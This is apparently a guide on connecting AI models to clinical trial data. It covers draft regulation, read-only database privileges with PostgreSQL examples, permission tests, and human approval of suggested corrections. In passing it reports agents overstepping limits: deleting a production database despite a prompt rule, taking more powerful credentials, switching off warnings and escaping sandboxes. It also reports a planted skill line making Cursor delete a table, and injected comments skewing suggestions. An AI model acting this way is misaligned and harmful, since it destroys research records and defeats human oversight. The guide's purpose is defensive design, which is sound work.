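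The full draft is available as *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectors. The draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Companies may use such models for other work, but people with adequate qualifications and training must always be responsible for ensuring the output is suitable.

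If the same rule applied to trials, correcting a validated potassium result would almost certainly count as critical, because it directly affects data integrity. It is less clear whether suggesting the correction would. The rule restricts use of the model, whatever its permissions, so removing write access would not be enough if the suggestion itself were a critical use. A company could argue that the model's effect is indirect because the coordinator makes the decision. The draft doesn't define "direct impact", so both readings are possible.

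In the consultation, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objected to this vagueness, arguing that without a definition, companies would apply the ban too widely and put off useful projects. It also objected to classifying every use as either critical or non-critical, since risk comes in degrees. It wanted companies to be free to use generative models in critical work after a rigorous risk assessment, and it preferred automatic monitoring that flags unusual outputs for an expert over human review of every output.

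ISPE represents an industry that wants to use these tools, but it was far from alone. EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the annex. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that Brendan Cuddy of EMA, speaking in April, called opposition to banning technologies by category one of the most significant themes.

The argument for the ban is that language models may be unable to pass the tests that the draft sets for other models. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, goes through them:

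- The test data must be new to the model, but a company that buys a language model usually can't find out what was in its training data.
- The system must record which features of the input led to each decision. A language model can explain its answer, but the explanation is more generated text and may not describe how it reached the answer.
- The model should report "undecided" when its confidence is low. A language model can give a high probability to a sentence that is false.
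- The company must control changes to the model, while the provider may be able to change it at any time.

Drapeau nevertheless thinks the ban matters less than it seems. People also give different answers on different days, and manufacturers deal with that through training, procedures and named responsibility. The draft takes the same approach when a less-tested model advises a person, because the company has to monitor the person's performance and may have to review every output. Drapeau would therefore test a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task, and repeat the test whenever one of them changes. This depends on people being able to catch a model's errors, which Drapeau concedes is difficult.

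A risk-based rule seems better for research data than a ban, although compliance with a ban is easy to inspect and doesn't rely on human reviewers catching errors. The same model can draft a query about a potassium value of 8.4 or overwrite the value, and only overwriting it can damage the record without anyone noticing. The proposed ban also requires a judgement about risk, since someone has to decide which uses are critical.

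The risk-based approach needs evidence, and a useful standard in the draft is that a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human processes. Data entry is an exception, since a model can be compared with Garza and colleagues' error rates for typing.

EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather more evidence. Experts presented their views on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed them in private on the second. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page on the event, the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI, and the agency was still considering what to do. It wanted to know how reliably technical safeguards detect invented data and how much human oversight is still needed alongside them. It also asked whether some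 critical decisions are unsuitable for these models regardless of the safeguards and oversight.

The ban is therefore still pending. The inspectors' work plan, as reported in *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, schedules the final text to go to the European Commission by the end of 2026, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. On 17 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still described the text as a draft.

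### Guidance on AI in drug development

The FDA has taken a different approach from the draft annex. As Drapeau describes it, the agency's January 2025 draft guidance sets out seven steps for deciding whether a model is credible enough for a defined "context of use". Assigning side-effect codes that nobody reviews is a different context from suggesting codes to a trained coder who can see the site's own words, and it would need much stronger evidence.

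In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had put AI-generated specifications and production records into use without adequate review by its quality unit, the department responsible for approving them. The FDA cited an existing rule about that department's duties. The case comes from manufacturing, but a trial team that accepted a model's corrections without checking them could expect a similar objection.

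In Europe, EMA's general position is that existing legal requirements apply to AI and that its use should be human-centred, as summarised in *New EMA Reflection Paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence*. EMA and the FDA have also published joint principles for good AI practice, according to notes from EMA (2026).

More specific European guidance is planned. EMA's June minutes list an annex on computerised systems in clinical trials, with a mature draft due in late 2026, and guidance on AI in clinical development, with a workshop planned for early 2027. A proposed EU law, the Biotech Act, has an article on AI in clinical trials and would have EMA write guidance on AI for every stage of a medicine's life. Pink Sheet's *AI/ML In Clinical Trials* reports that in the United Kingdom, the documents sponsors submit before an inspection must include details of how the sponsors use AI.

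A team starting a three-year trial now should expect the rules on AI to become more specific before the trial ends. The team would be sensible to keep a short description of which model it uses, for which records and at which level, since an inspector may want one anyway.

### Studies outside drug regulation

Drug regulation can apply to a university that tests a medicine even if the university has no plans to sell it. The EMA guideline covers trials of investigational medicines and does not exempt academic ones, and the Danish Medicines Agency's *Common deviations related to data-handling, etc. in investigator-initiated trials* refers researchers to it. ICH E6(R3) is mainly for trials whose results will go to regulators, but its principles may also apply to other trials of medicines, depending on local requirements.

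None of the texts above applies to a survey of sleep habits or a classroom experiment. The researchers still have to follow data protection law if participants are identifiable, along with any requirements set by their ethics committee, funder and university. Those requirements vary, so the team should check them before connecting a model to the data.

Such a team can choose its own level of formality, but the basic trial requirements are worth copying because they take so little work. One principle of ICH E6(R3), which Bregnhoj (2025) quotes in a presentation on data governance, calls for efficient and robust ways of managing records that preserve their integrity and traceability. For a small study, this could mean leaving the raw data alone and applying corrections by script, as the tuberculosis study did. A comment next to each correction would give the old and new values, the date, the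 source and the approver's name. If a model drafted the correction, another comment can record that. The team should do this from the first correction, because the history will be very hard to reconstruct later if a journal or regulator wants to see it.

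## Setting permissions so that the model can read but not write

In the invented blood pressure trial, potassium results are at level 2, so the model may suggest a correction but a person has to type it. That rule has no effect until software blocks the model's attempts to write. Several kinds of control could do this, and they differ mainly in who can override them.

### Where to put the restriction

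The weakest control is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never edit the database". The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had been given a written rule like this.

A "read-only" label on a tool isn't much stronger, though it looks more technical. Many assistants connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets developers label a tool read-only. The standard's maintainers stress that these labels are only hints, since a server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A wrong label can even increase the risk, because the assistant's software may skip the confirmation prompt for a tool labeled read-only.

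A read-only session setting is better because the database itself enforces it. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a program can make its session read-only, and the database then rejects commands that add, change or delete rows in ordinary tables. But according to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, the setting is only a default, which the same program can override for any single transaction. A guide to the database's settings, postgresqlco.nf's *default_transaction_read_only*, recommends it for preventing accidents and warns that it is "not really a security setting".

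A database privilege is a permission that an administrator grants to an account. The database checks the account's privileges each time it sends a command, and the account can't give itself more privileges.

| Control | Who can override it |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model, by not following it, or anyone who can put text in front of the model |
| "Read-only" label on a tool | Whoever writes or updates the tool |
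| Read-only session setting | Any program that uses the session |
| Database privilege | The owner of the data, a database administrator, or someone they have authorised to grant rights |

The restriction belongs in the data store because every route to the data ends there. An agent might use the tool the team built for it, a script it has just written or a command-line program already on the machine. Read-only privileges on the agent's account restrict all three, as long as they connect with that account, while a limit built into the tool restricts only the tool.

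Migdal (2026) argues that privileges are not enough, because a database account looks the same whether a person or a model following a bad instruction is using it. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* describes a controlled demonstration in which a developer asks the coding agent Cursor to carry out a task from a ticket. Cursor loads a "skill", a file of reusable instructions that the team uses for tickets. One line in the file says to delete a table of insurance claims, and Cursor deletes it. Migdal recommends a security layer that judges the intent behind each action.

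The article comes from a security vendor, but its argument is persuasive for an agent that needs to write, because the same privilege permits both good and bad deletions. An assistant that only makes suggestions never needs to delete anything. A read-only account would have blocked the deletion whatever the skill contained, and nobody would have had to judge the agent's intent.

### A separate account for the assistant

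The first step is to give the assistant its own account on every system it uses. It should not use the coordinator's login, the statistician's login or the one that the data capture system uses to reach its database. The team can then limit the assistant's permissions, find its activity in the logs and disable its account without locking anyone else out.

One account may not be enough if groups of staff with different reading rights use the assistant. Suppose coordinators can see only participants at their own hospital, but the assistant can read data from all ten hospitals. A coordinator could then ask the assistant about participants elsewhere. Staff could also learn this way who received the drug and who received the placebo. Each group therefore needs a separate assistant account, with no more access than the people using it. The software should also log which person made each request,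 since the database will record only the assistant's account.

Many research groups never work directly with the database because their university or a vendor runs the data capture system, but they can set the same limits on accounts within that system. REDCap, for example, has separate rights for exporting and importing data through its programming interface, which other software uses to reach it. The assistant's account should have only the export right, and its exports should leave out identifying fields. The assistant should not use a coordinator's personal token, because that token has the coordinator's rights.

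### Read rights on chosen views

The next step is to decide what the account can read. A view is a saved query that people can use like a table. It can show a participant's study code and potassium results while leaving out the name, date of birth and treatment group. David J. (2015) explained on a PostgreSQL mailing list that an account can read a view without rights to the tables underneath.

PostgreSQL is a good starting point because new tables are closed by default. According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, only the owner or a superuser (an administrator exempt from permission checks) can do anything with a new table until someone grants access. The following commands, which a superuser would run, give the assistant access to one view. They assume that a role called `trial_owner` owns the trial's tables, which are in a schema (a named group of database objects) called `trial`.

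```sql
-- The assistant's own account; set its password separately
CREATE ROLE assistant LOGIN;

-- A view with only the columns the assistant needs
CREATE SCHEMA for_assistant;
CREATE VIEW for_assistant.potassium AS
  SELECT participant_code, visit, result, unit, collected_on
  FROM trial.lab_results
  WHERE test = 'potassium';
ALTER VIEW for_assistant.potassium OWNER TO trial_owner;

-- Remove rights that every account has automatically
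REVOKE ALL ON DATABASE trialdb FROM PUBLIC;
REVOKE CREATE ON SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;
REVOKE EXECUTE ON ALL ROUTINES IN SCHEMA trial FROM PUBLIC;
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE trial_owner
  REVOKE EXECUTE ON ROUTINES FROM PUBLIC;

-- Grant the three rights the assistant needs
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE trialdb TO assistant;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA for_assistant TO assistant;
GRANT SELECT ON for_assistant.potassium TO assistant;
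```

The last three lines let the assistant connect to the database, use objects in the `for_assistant` schema and read the potassium view. *Privileges*, begriffs' copy of the manual, lists 15 kinds of privilege in PostgreSQL 18. The assistant needs none of the others, which include adding, changing and deleting rows.

`PUBLIC` in these commands means every account, present and future, so the `REVOKE` lines can stop the data capture system from working if it relies on rights granted to `PUBLIC`. The administrator should try the commands on a test copy first, and grant other accounts the rights they need by name. Any other schemas that contain functions need the same commands.

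Two mistakes would undo the restriction. One is granting `ALL` on the view instead of `SELECT`. PostgreSQL applies edits made through a simple view like this one to the real table, using the rights of the view's owner, so the assistant could change potassium results without any rights to the table. The other is letting the assistant own a database object, or making it a member of a role that does. The right to drop or alter an object comes with ownership, and no one can revoke it separately, according to the manual page that Crunchy Data reproduces.

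### Why a read-only account can still write through a function

A stored function is code that the database keeps and runs on request. PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION* lets the function's author choose whose permissions apply. The default, `SECURITY INVOKER`, gives the function only the caller's permissions. If the author chooses `SECURITY DEFINER`, the function runs with its owner's permissions, as CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* (2019) explains.

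Running a function with its owner's rights can be useful. Suppose the trial has a function that closes a data query and records who closed it. Data managers can run it without permission to edit the query table directly, so they can't close a query without leaving a record. But the function writes to the table for anyone who can run it, and that may include the assistant. PostgreSQL lets every account run functions by default, according to *Privileges* in Postgres Pro's copy of the manual.

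The script above takes the default permission to run functions away from everyone, for existing functions and any that `trial_owner` creates later. The administrator then grants permission for each function to the people who need it. A tool that accepts only `SELECT` commands, which read data, isn't enough because a `SELECT` command can call a function. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* also recommends tight control over who can create functions and other objects, since one account can end up running code that another account planted.

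The read-only session setting is still worth turning on for the assistant's account. Unless a program switches it off, it blocks ordinary table changes made by direct commands or by functions, including functions the administrator overlooked.

### Live database, replica, snapshot or report

Instead of letting the assistant read the live database, the team can give it a replica (a continuously updated copy), a snapshot from the night before, or an exported report.

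| Source | Freshness | Load on the live database | What a mistake in the permissions could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live database | Current | Every query competes with data entry | All the data, and possibly the ability to change them |
| Replica | Usually seconds behind | Little | All the data, for reading |
| Snapshot | As old as the last copy | Only while copying | Whatever the team copied |
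| Exported report | As old as the last export | Only while the report runs | The contents of the report |

A standby, the usual kind of PostgreSQL replica, rejects changes from every account, including an administrator's, for as long as it remains a standby. This makes it a strong second barrier. However, it also copies the live database's accounts and passwords, so the assistant's credential will work on both unless the network settings block the assistant's machine from the live one. Other kinds of replica accept changes, so the team should check which kind it has.

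A snapshot lets the team remove data before the assistant gets access. If names and treatment groups never enter the copy, no mistake in its permissions can reveal them. A snapshot also lets the team reconstruct later what data the model had when it made a suggestion. However, snapshots go out of date. A coordinator may correct 8.4 to 4.8 in the morning, and the model may suggest the same correction in the afternoon because its copy still contains the error. Each suggestion should therefore include the date of the snapshot it was based on.

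Exported reports are the simplest option for a team without a database administrator. CRIO, which sells software to clinical research sites, recommends them over connecting an assistant to a site's full dataset. In its suggested setup, the software saves chosen reports to a Google Drive folder on a schedule, and the assistant reads the newest file. This takes minutes to set up, while the full connection takes hours or days, but the assistant can only answer questions that the reports cover. CRIO is promoting its own product, though the same trade-off would apply to other systems. Anyone can also open a report to see exactly what the assistant can read, which is much harder to do with database permissions. The assistant should have only viewing rights in that folder.

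For most data checking, a nightly snapshot is probably the best choice. Sites often take days to answer a query, so a delay of a few hours rarely matters. Looking for dangerous potassium results is more urgent, but the automatic range check already runs when the coordinator saves the page. If the team needs fresher data, a replica is safer than the live database.

### A short list of tools

Database permissions don't limit what the assistant can do elsewhere, so the team also has to choose which tools to give it. In the blood pressure trial, three might be enough: one that fetches a participant's laboratory results, one that lists open queries, and one that saves a suggestion to the staging area. Each tool accepts only a few kinds of input, such as a participant code, so it is easy to test.

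A general tool that runs any database query is more useful for exploring data. With the permissions above, it can't change the record, but the team should expect some slow or confusing queries and run them on a snapshot. The model should not have tools for running commands, sending email or browsing the web unless the task requires them. Code that the model writes and runs needs separate limits.

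Making read-only the default also helps. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its MCP tools, but Model Context Protocol reports that only about 17% of users turn it on. Some of the others surely need write access, but people often leave a safe option off when they have to find it and turn it on themselves.

### Keeping write credentials out of reach

These restrictions don't help if the model can find a more powerful credential, as PocketOS's agent did. The process that writes accepted changes needs a write credential, so it should run under a different account from the assistant's tools, preferably on a different machine. The machine where the assistant's tools run should have no write credentials in configuration files, environment variables (settings that programs inherit when they start), shared folders or logged-in browser sessions.

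This step is still necessary with newer, better-behaved models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that one of Anthropic's models now breaks out of sandboxes (environments meant to isolate programs) less often. It may still do so occasionally, but no model can use a credential that it can't reach.

A write credential is also dangerous when the model is trying to do something harmless. Prisma is a toolkit for managing the structure of databases. Before planning a change, older versions replay all the earlier changes in a scratch copy, called the shadow database, to work out what the real database should look like. Prisma erases this copy at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. It normally creates the copy itself, but with some hosting companies the developer has to enter its address. Prisma's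 documentation warns that entering the main database's address there might delete all the data.

In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a user reports running a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, and giving the live database's address as the shadow address. The command deleted every table, and the user's hosting plan didn't include automatic backups. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) illustrates the shadow database's dangers with a developer who, ten minutes into a session with an agent, finds every table in a live database empty.

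"Compare" and "plan" sound like read-only commands. A team that approved commands by name could easily have allowed them, and a model could choose one for a task that required no changes. If the credential had not allowed deletion, the first step would have failed with an error and the data would have survived.

Madden, who leads the team behind Prisma's open-source software, also explains why warnings tend not to help. When a warning stops an automated run, the error message may name the option that turns the warning off, and an agent trying to finish its task uses that option. The article promotes a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database and no command for wiping everything. But it concedes that no tool can stop a process with the right credentials from connecting to the database directly, and concludes that the real fix is to take away those credentials.

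Prisma plans a solution similar to the arrangement for accepted changes. A developer or agent will ask a separate service to make a change, and only that service will be able to modify the live database. The service can test the change on a copy first and will back up the original before changing it. This protects against accidents, but a token that can request any change is still a form of write access. For research data, the service should also require a person to accept each change.

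### Backups under a different credential

A backup should survive the loss of every credential that the assistant or the data capture system uses. Madden mentions an agent that deleted a hosted database and its snapshots, and PocketOS similarly lost its backups with its database. The simplest protection is to keep backups in a separate account, ideally with another provider. The nightly backup process should be able to add copies but not delete or overwrite old ones. Many storage services can enforce this by locking each copy for a fixed period.

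A replica doesn't count as a backup, because it copies a deletion within seconds. The assistant's snapshot doesn't count either if the assistant's account can alter it. To recover from damage that nobody notices at first, the team needs older copies as well as recent ones. It could keep one backup from each month until the study ends, in addition to the daily copies it keeps for 90 days. Someone should also restore a copy from time to time to check that the backups work.

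### What read-only access does not protect

Read-only access can still do harm, especially to participants' privacy, because whatever the assistant reads may go to the company that runs the model. CRIO advises sites to check whether the provider trains on customers' data and how long it keeps the data, and warns that free versions often train on users' inputs by default. It also suggests that US sites may need a business associate agreement, the contract that US health privacy law requires when an outside company handles identifiable health information.

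Leaving names out of views and snapshots reduces the risk of identifying people, but may not remove it. A rare diagnosis combined with a hospital and a visit date can identify someone, and staff sometimes type names or phone numbers into comment fields.

Text inside the data can also distort the model's suggestions. Language models can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from instructions in the material they read. A comment such as "potassium results for this visit already checked, ignore" might lead the model to leave a wrong value off its list, even if the coordinator meant the note for a colleague. Someone could also plant such text on purpose, in a diary entry or an uploaded document. Read-only access doesn't prevent this, because the model can omit a value from its list without writing to the database. The team can leave free text out of the assistant's views when the task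 doesn't need it. When the task does need it, the reviewer should be able to see the text that the model read.

The two problems are worse together. The software developer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta", because instructions hidden in the text could lead the model to send private data to an attacker. An assistant that reads participants' records and comments already has access to private data and untrusted text. That is the main reason to leave email and web browsing off its list of tools, and to let its machine connect only to the data source, the staging area and the model's provider. According to Model Context Protocol, a tool's risk depends on which other tools are available in the same session.

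### Testing the permissions

Before the assistant sees real data, someone should try to write with its account and confirm that every attempt fails. The tester should use the assistant's credential on the assistant's machine, but run the commands directly instead of asking the model to try them. A model might refuse to delete a table, and the tester would then not learn whether the database would have blocked the command.

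The test could itself do damage if the permissions are wrong. The tester should therefore start with a copy that has the same permissions and made-up participants. On the real system, the tester can list the account's privileges for every table and function, then make the attempts on a dummy record. These attempts should all fail:

| Attempt | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Add, change or delete a potassium result, both in the table and through the view | Basic write rights |
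| Empty, alter or drop a table | Ownership and rights to delete everything |
| Create a table, function or trigger (code that runs when data change) | The right to add new objects |
| Run each stored function that changes data | Functions that use their owner's rights |
| Turn off the read-only session setting, then change a value | Whether privileges hold without the setting |
| Switch to a more powerful role, or grant the account a new right | Role membership |
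| Import a record through the data capture system's programming interface | Routes that bypass the database account |
| Change or delete an audit trail entry | Protection of the history |
| Overwrite or delete a backup or an exported report | Permissions on file storage |
| Connect to the live database, if the assistant should use only a copy | Network settings |

The tester should also try to read something outside the approved views, such as the list of treatment groups, and search the assistant's machine for other credentials.

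When the tester checks that the model's edits fail, at least one approved read has to succeed during the same test. Otherwise, an expired password or a broken network connection might explain all the failures. A "permission denied" message is good evidence that the permissions blocked an edit, whereas an error about a misspelled table name shows only that the tester made a typing error.

The team should keep the commands, the full error messages, the list of privileges and the script that set them. The record should also include the date, the tester's name, the software versions and the list of tools, but never the password. The team should compare the data before and after the test to check that nothing changed. The database log should show the failed attempts under the assistant's account, which also confirms that the logging works.

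The team should repeat the test whenever someone adds a table, function or tool, changes a role, upgrades the database or data capture system, or restores the data from a backup. It should also do so at database lock, when potassium results move from level 2 to level 1. It's also worth testing every few months even if nothing seems to have changed, because administrators sometimes grant a temporary right and forget to remove it. Replacing the model doesn't by itself require a new test, because the database enforces the same permissions whichever model is connected. But the provider's update may also add new tools, so someone should compare the current list of tools with the approved one.

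## Turning a suggestion into an approved change

With these permissions, the assistant can save a suggestion to the staging area but can't change the record. A person has to decide on the suggestion, and the record then has to change exactly as that person decided. Both steps can go wrong, even for a single potassium result.

Suppose the assistant reads the blood pressure trial's nightly snapshot and finds a potassium of 45 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) for participant 0212 at visit 3. The range check should have opened a query, but the team had paused it that week to repair a fault. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline on computerised systems, the team should document and justify such a pause. Because the participant's two earlier results were 4.4 and 4.6, the assistant suggests that someone probably left out a decimal point and that the true result is 4.5.

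### Why the model should suggest a question

The model correctly flagged 45 as an error, since nobody could survive with that much potassium in their blood. But a missing decimal point is only one explanation. Albumin, a blood protein that often appears on the same laboratory report, is normally about 35 to 50 grams per litre, so the coordinator may have copied 45 from the wrong line. The true potassium could then be anything, including 6.3, which is high enough for the trial's doctors to stop the drug. In that case, changing 45 to 4.5 would make the error harder to notice, because 4.5 is a normal potassium result.

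The site can settle the matter by checking the laboratory report, so the right suggestion is a query that asks it to do so and leaves out the 4.5. The University of Arizona's *Correcting Errors Source Documents* (2026) tells research staff not to correct a record until they are certain of the right information. They should also tell the principal investigator if the error may have affected a participant's safety, which is possible here if the true result was 6.3 and nobody acted on it.

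Many queries don't lead to a correction. *Electronic Versus Traditional Data Collection* reports that about a third of the queries in a small randomised trial of pain treatment required no intervention. Lockery, Collyer and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming challenges to data quality in the ASPREE clinical trial*, report that some out-of-range values in a study of aspirin in 19,114 older adults were accurate. A model that replaced every suspicious value with its best guess would have made some of those accurate values wrong.

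A query can also lead to a new measurement. *Reproducibility in pharmacometrics applied in a phase III trial of BCG-vaccination* reports that sending queries during the trial was useful because staff could still repeat a wrong measurement, such as a participant's weight. If the laboratory report for participant 0212 also looks doubtful, the site can take another blood sample and enter the result with its own date, which nobody would think to do if the record already showed 4.5.

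The model may need explicit instructions about wording. *Prediction of Query Outcomes in the Setting of Observational Studies*, by Schena, Mignani and colleagues, reports that of 28,175 queries, 41% contained the word "amend" and 46% contained "check". "Amend" implies that the value is wrong, so a model that imitates old queries could easily write one that tells a site to change a value it should only check.

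### What to store with each suggestion

The staging area should hold enough information for someone to understand the suggestion months later. For the potassium result, it might look like this:

| Item | Suggestion 1047 |
|---|---|
| Target field | Participant 0212, visit 3, potassium result |
| Old value and its version | 45 mmol/L, version 1 |
| Proposed content | Query: "Potassium of 45 mmol/L is outside the expected range. Please check it against the laboratory report, then correct or confirm it." |
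| Source passage | Potassium at visit 1: 4.4; at visit 2: 4.6; expected range: 2.5 to 6.5 |
| Model and prompt version | The model's exact release; laboratory review prompt, version 6 |
| Time | 9 March, 02:14 UTC, from the snapshot of 9 March, 00:00 UTC |

The version number goes up by one whenever anyone changes the field. Comparing only the values could miss a change. A coordinator might correct 45 to 4.5, notice that the report belongs to another participant, and restore 45 while looking for the right report. The value would be the same as when the model read it, but the version would now be 3.

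The source passage should contain the text the model relied on, not just a link, because the team may delete old snapshots. Here the passage contains two earlier results and a range but nothing about the blood sample from visit 3, which also reveals a weakness in the model's reasoning.

If the model's full output includes the guess of 4.5, the team can store the guess but hide it from the coordinator so that it doesn't influence the site's answer. Comparing such guesses with the sites' answers later would show how often the model guesses correctly. If prompt version 6 turns out to confuse units, the team can use the recorded version number to find every suggestion the model made with it.

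The assistant's account should be able to add suggestions but not edit or delete them. Otherwise, the model could change a suggestion after someone had approved it.

### Accepting, editing or rejecting it

For the potassium suggestion, a data manager decides whether to send the query, and the site coordinator decides whether to change the value.

| Decision | Data manager, on the draft query | Coordinator, on a proposed new value |
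|---|---|---|
| Accept | The query's history shows the text, the data manager's name and the time. The potassium's audit trail gets no new entry, because the value is still 45. | The audit trail shows the old and new values, the coordinator's name, the time and the reason, with a link to the suggestion. |
| Edit | The query's history also keeps the model's draft next to the text that the data manager sent. | The audit trail shows the value that the coordinator chose. The suggestion record keeps the model's value. |
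| Reject | The suggestion record shows who rejected it, when and why. No query goes out. | The value stays the same. The suggestion record shows who rejected it, when and why. |

If the model's draft had ended with "Should this be 4.5?", the data manager would have deleted that sentence, which counts as an edit, and sent the rest.

The coordinator then opens the laboratory report, which shows a potassium of 4.5 mmol/L. The RECOVERY trial's *Resolving data queries in OpenClinica* (2020), written for another electronic data capture system, gives a good procedure for the next step. Site staff begin their answer with "CHANGE OF DATA REQUIRED" and state the correct information and where they found it. They then enter the new value separately, and the system asks for a reason. In the blood pressure trial, the coordinator would answer that the laboratory report shows 4.5 mmol/L, type 4.5 into the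 form, and give "decimal point omitted; laboratory report shows 4.5" as the reason.

The coordinator should check that reason before saving it because, according to *Data Entry Processes*, nobody can edit it afterwards. The audit trail then shows the change from 45 to 4.5, and the original entry keeps its date and time.

The data manager reads the coordinator's answer before closing the query and can reject an unclear or unacceptable explanation. In the studies that Schena and colleagues examined, 13.1% of the queries that data managers had raised by hand ended in a rejection. According to Prokscha's *Cleaning Data*, the system permanently keeps the query and the site's response, in addition to the audit trail. If the query links to suggestion 1047, an inspector can trace the correction from the model's initial flag to the final value.

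Rejections are worth storing too. If the data manager rejects a suggestion because the site has already explained the value, the assistant should be able to read that decision. Otherwise, it may make the same suggestion every night.

This process also works in studies without patients. *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* describes a preclinical research network in which a coordinating centre sends range-check errors to the laboratories as REDCap queries and emails the technician if a query is still open after 48 hours.

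### When the value changes in the meantime

Suggestions and queries often wait for days, and the data can change in the meantime. In the cancer study *Feasibility assessment of an EHR-integrated research platform for prospective data collection*, the median time to resolve a query was 5.1 days, and about a fifth of queries took more than two weeks.

At level 2, this rarely does much harm. If someone has already corrected the potassium, the coordinator sees the new value before typing anything. Level 3 is riskier because a separate process writes the value and checks only what it was built to check.

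Suppose the team has moved potassium to level 3, with an "approve" button that works only after the coordinator has opened the laboratory report. On Tuesday morning, the coordinator reads 4.5 in the report, enters it in answer to the query and presses the button, which schedules the change to be written that evening. In the afternoon, the laboratory calls to say that it mixed up two samples and the correct result is 6.3. A second coordinator types 6.3 directly into the form. If the process then writes 4.5, it will overwrite the correct result, which is dangerously high.

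The approved change is stale, because it would replace version 1 of the value and the record now holds version 2. A version check blocks it. In a database that the team runs itself, the process could use this command:

```sql
UPDATE trial.lab_results
SET result = 4.5, version = version + 1
WHERE result_id = 20817 AND version = 1;
```

The database looks for result 20817 at version 1 but finds version 2, so it changes nothing. It reports zero updated rows, not an error. The process must treat that as a refusal and return the suggestion to a person. It should not look up the new version number and try again, because nobody has approved replacing 6.3 with 4.5.

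This works only if every edit raises the version number, including manual edits. The check and the write must also happen together, as they do in this command, or another edit could happen between them. If a data capture system keeps the audit trail, the process should write through that system instead of changing its tables directly. If a system doesn't offer a conditional write, the process can read the value just before changing it, which leaves a short gap but is much better than no check.

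The evidence can also go out of date. If the laboratory had issued a corrected report but nobody had entered 6.3 yet, the field would still be at version 1 and the outdated change would go through. The approval should also identify the version of the laboratory report that the coordinator read. If the software has access to new reports, it can check for one before making the change.

### What "approved" should mean

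The version check protects the old value, but it doesn't show that anyone approved the new one. A log entry such as "coordinator approved suggestion 1047 at 10:12" doesn't show this either, because after the coordinator clicks, software might round the number, choose the wrong visit or also change the unit. The log would still be accurate, even though the coordinator never approved the change that was made.

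At level 2, this gap hardly exists, because the coordinator approves the change by making it. Level 3 separates approving the change from making it, and deployed agent products have failed at this point. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three such products. In 12, the approval didn't cover the action the software carried out. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed, for example when someone rewrote an approved script.

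One remedy is to tie the approval to a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the full content of the change. Altering any of that content, even slightly, produces a different hash. The hash should cover the participant, the visit, the field, the old value and its version, the new value and the unit. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling agents, uses a hash this way because permission to write to a particular place doesn't settle what an agent may write there. For example, approval to correct the potassium field should not allow an agent to enter a number other than the approved one.

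People can also withdraw an approval. Suppose the coordinator approves 4.5, realises that the report belongs to another participant, and cancels the approval before the process runs. The potassium field is still at version 1, and the content still matches its hash, so both checks pass. The process must also confirm that the approval is still in force at the moment it writes the value.

A model can't be relied on to notice the withdrawal. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions stated the approval rule, then changed the facts behind the approval. When they weren't told of the change, all five usually went ahead without valid approval, even when they could have discovered it by checking. Telling them in time prevented nearly all such actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

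### Guarded commits

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more complete arrangement. A commit is the moment when a change takes effect. Only one program, the adapter, holds the write credential. Each decision goes into a ledger with the evidence that the person saw. Software can add entries to the ledger but can't alter existing ones. A separate manager program fixes the rules and the visible part of the ledger when a request begins, and the approved content when the person decides.

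The design was intended for software changes, translations and similar work, but it fits the potassium correction well. The adapter writes 4.5 only if four checks succeed.

**An approval is valid only for the route the request takes.** A request can reach the adapter by different routes, and each requires the right kind of approval. In the blood pressure trial, the coordinator might approve changes before the investigator has signed for a visit, while the investigator must approve them afterwards. If the coordinator approves 4.5 without noticing that the investigator signed an hour ago, the request takes the post-signature route without the investigator's approval, and the adapter rejects it. The record of the route always comes from the workflow software, never from the model.

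The person must have made the decision under the policy version, and with the ledger of earlier decisions, that the manager fixed at the start of the request. Suppose the coordinator approves 4.5 on Tuesday under version 3 of the policy, but a network fault prevents the write. On Wednesday, the team adopts version 4, which requires a copy of the laboratory report with each approval. The software starts a new request under version 4 and submits Tuesday's approval. The adapter rejects it, and the coordinator has to decide again with the report attached.

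It makes sense to start the request when the coordinator opens the suggestion, not when the model creates it. If the suggestion waits for five days, the rules fixed when the model created it may be out of date.

**The adapter checks that the content matches the approved hash.** If a program that prepares the request rounds 4.5 to 5 because someone set up the field for whole numbers, the hash changes and the adapter rejects the content. If a reviewer edits a suggestion, the ledger stores separate hashes for the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter will write only the result.

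**Any reused approval is valid.** Software can reuse a past decision instead of asking a reviewer again only if the rules are the same, the circumstances match exactly on every point the policy lists, and the earlier reviewer still has the necessary authority. The software must also add a new ledger entry that leads back to the original decision. Reuse would be reasonable if a technical fault had stopped the write and nothing else had changed.

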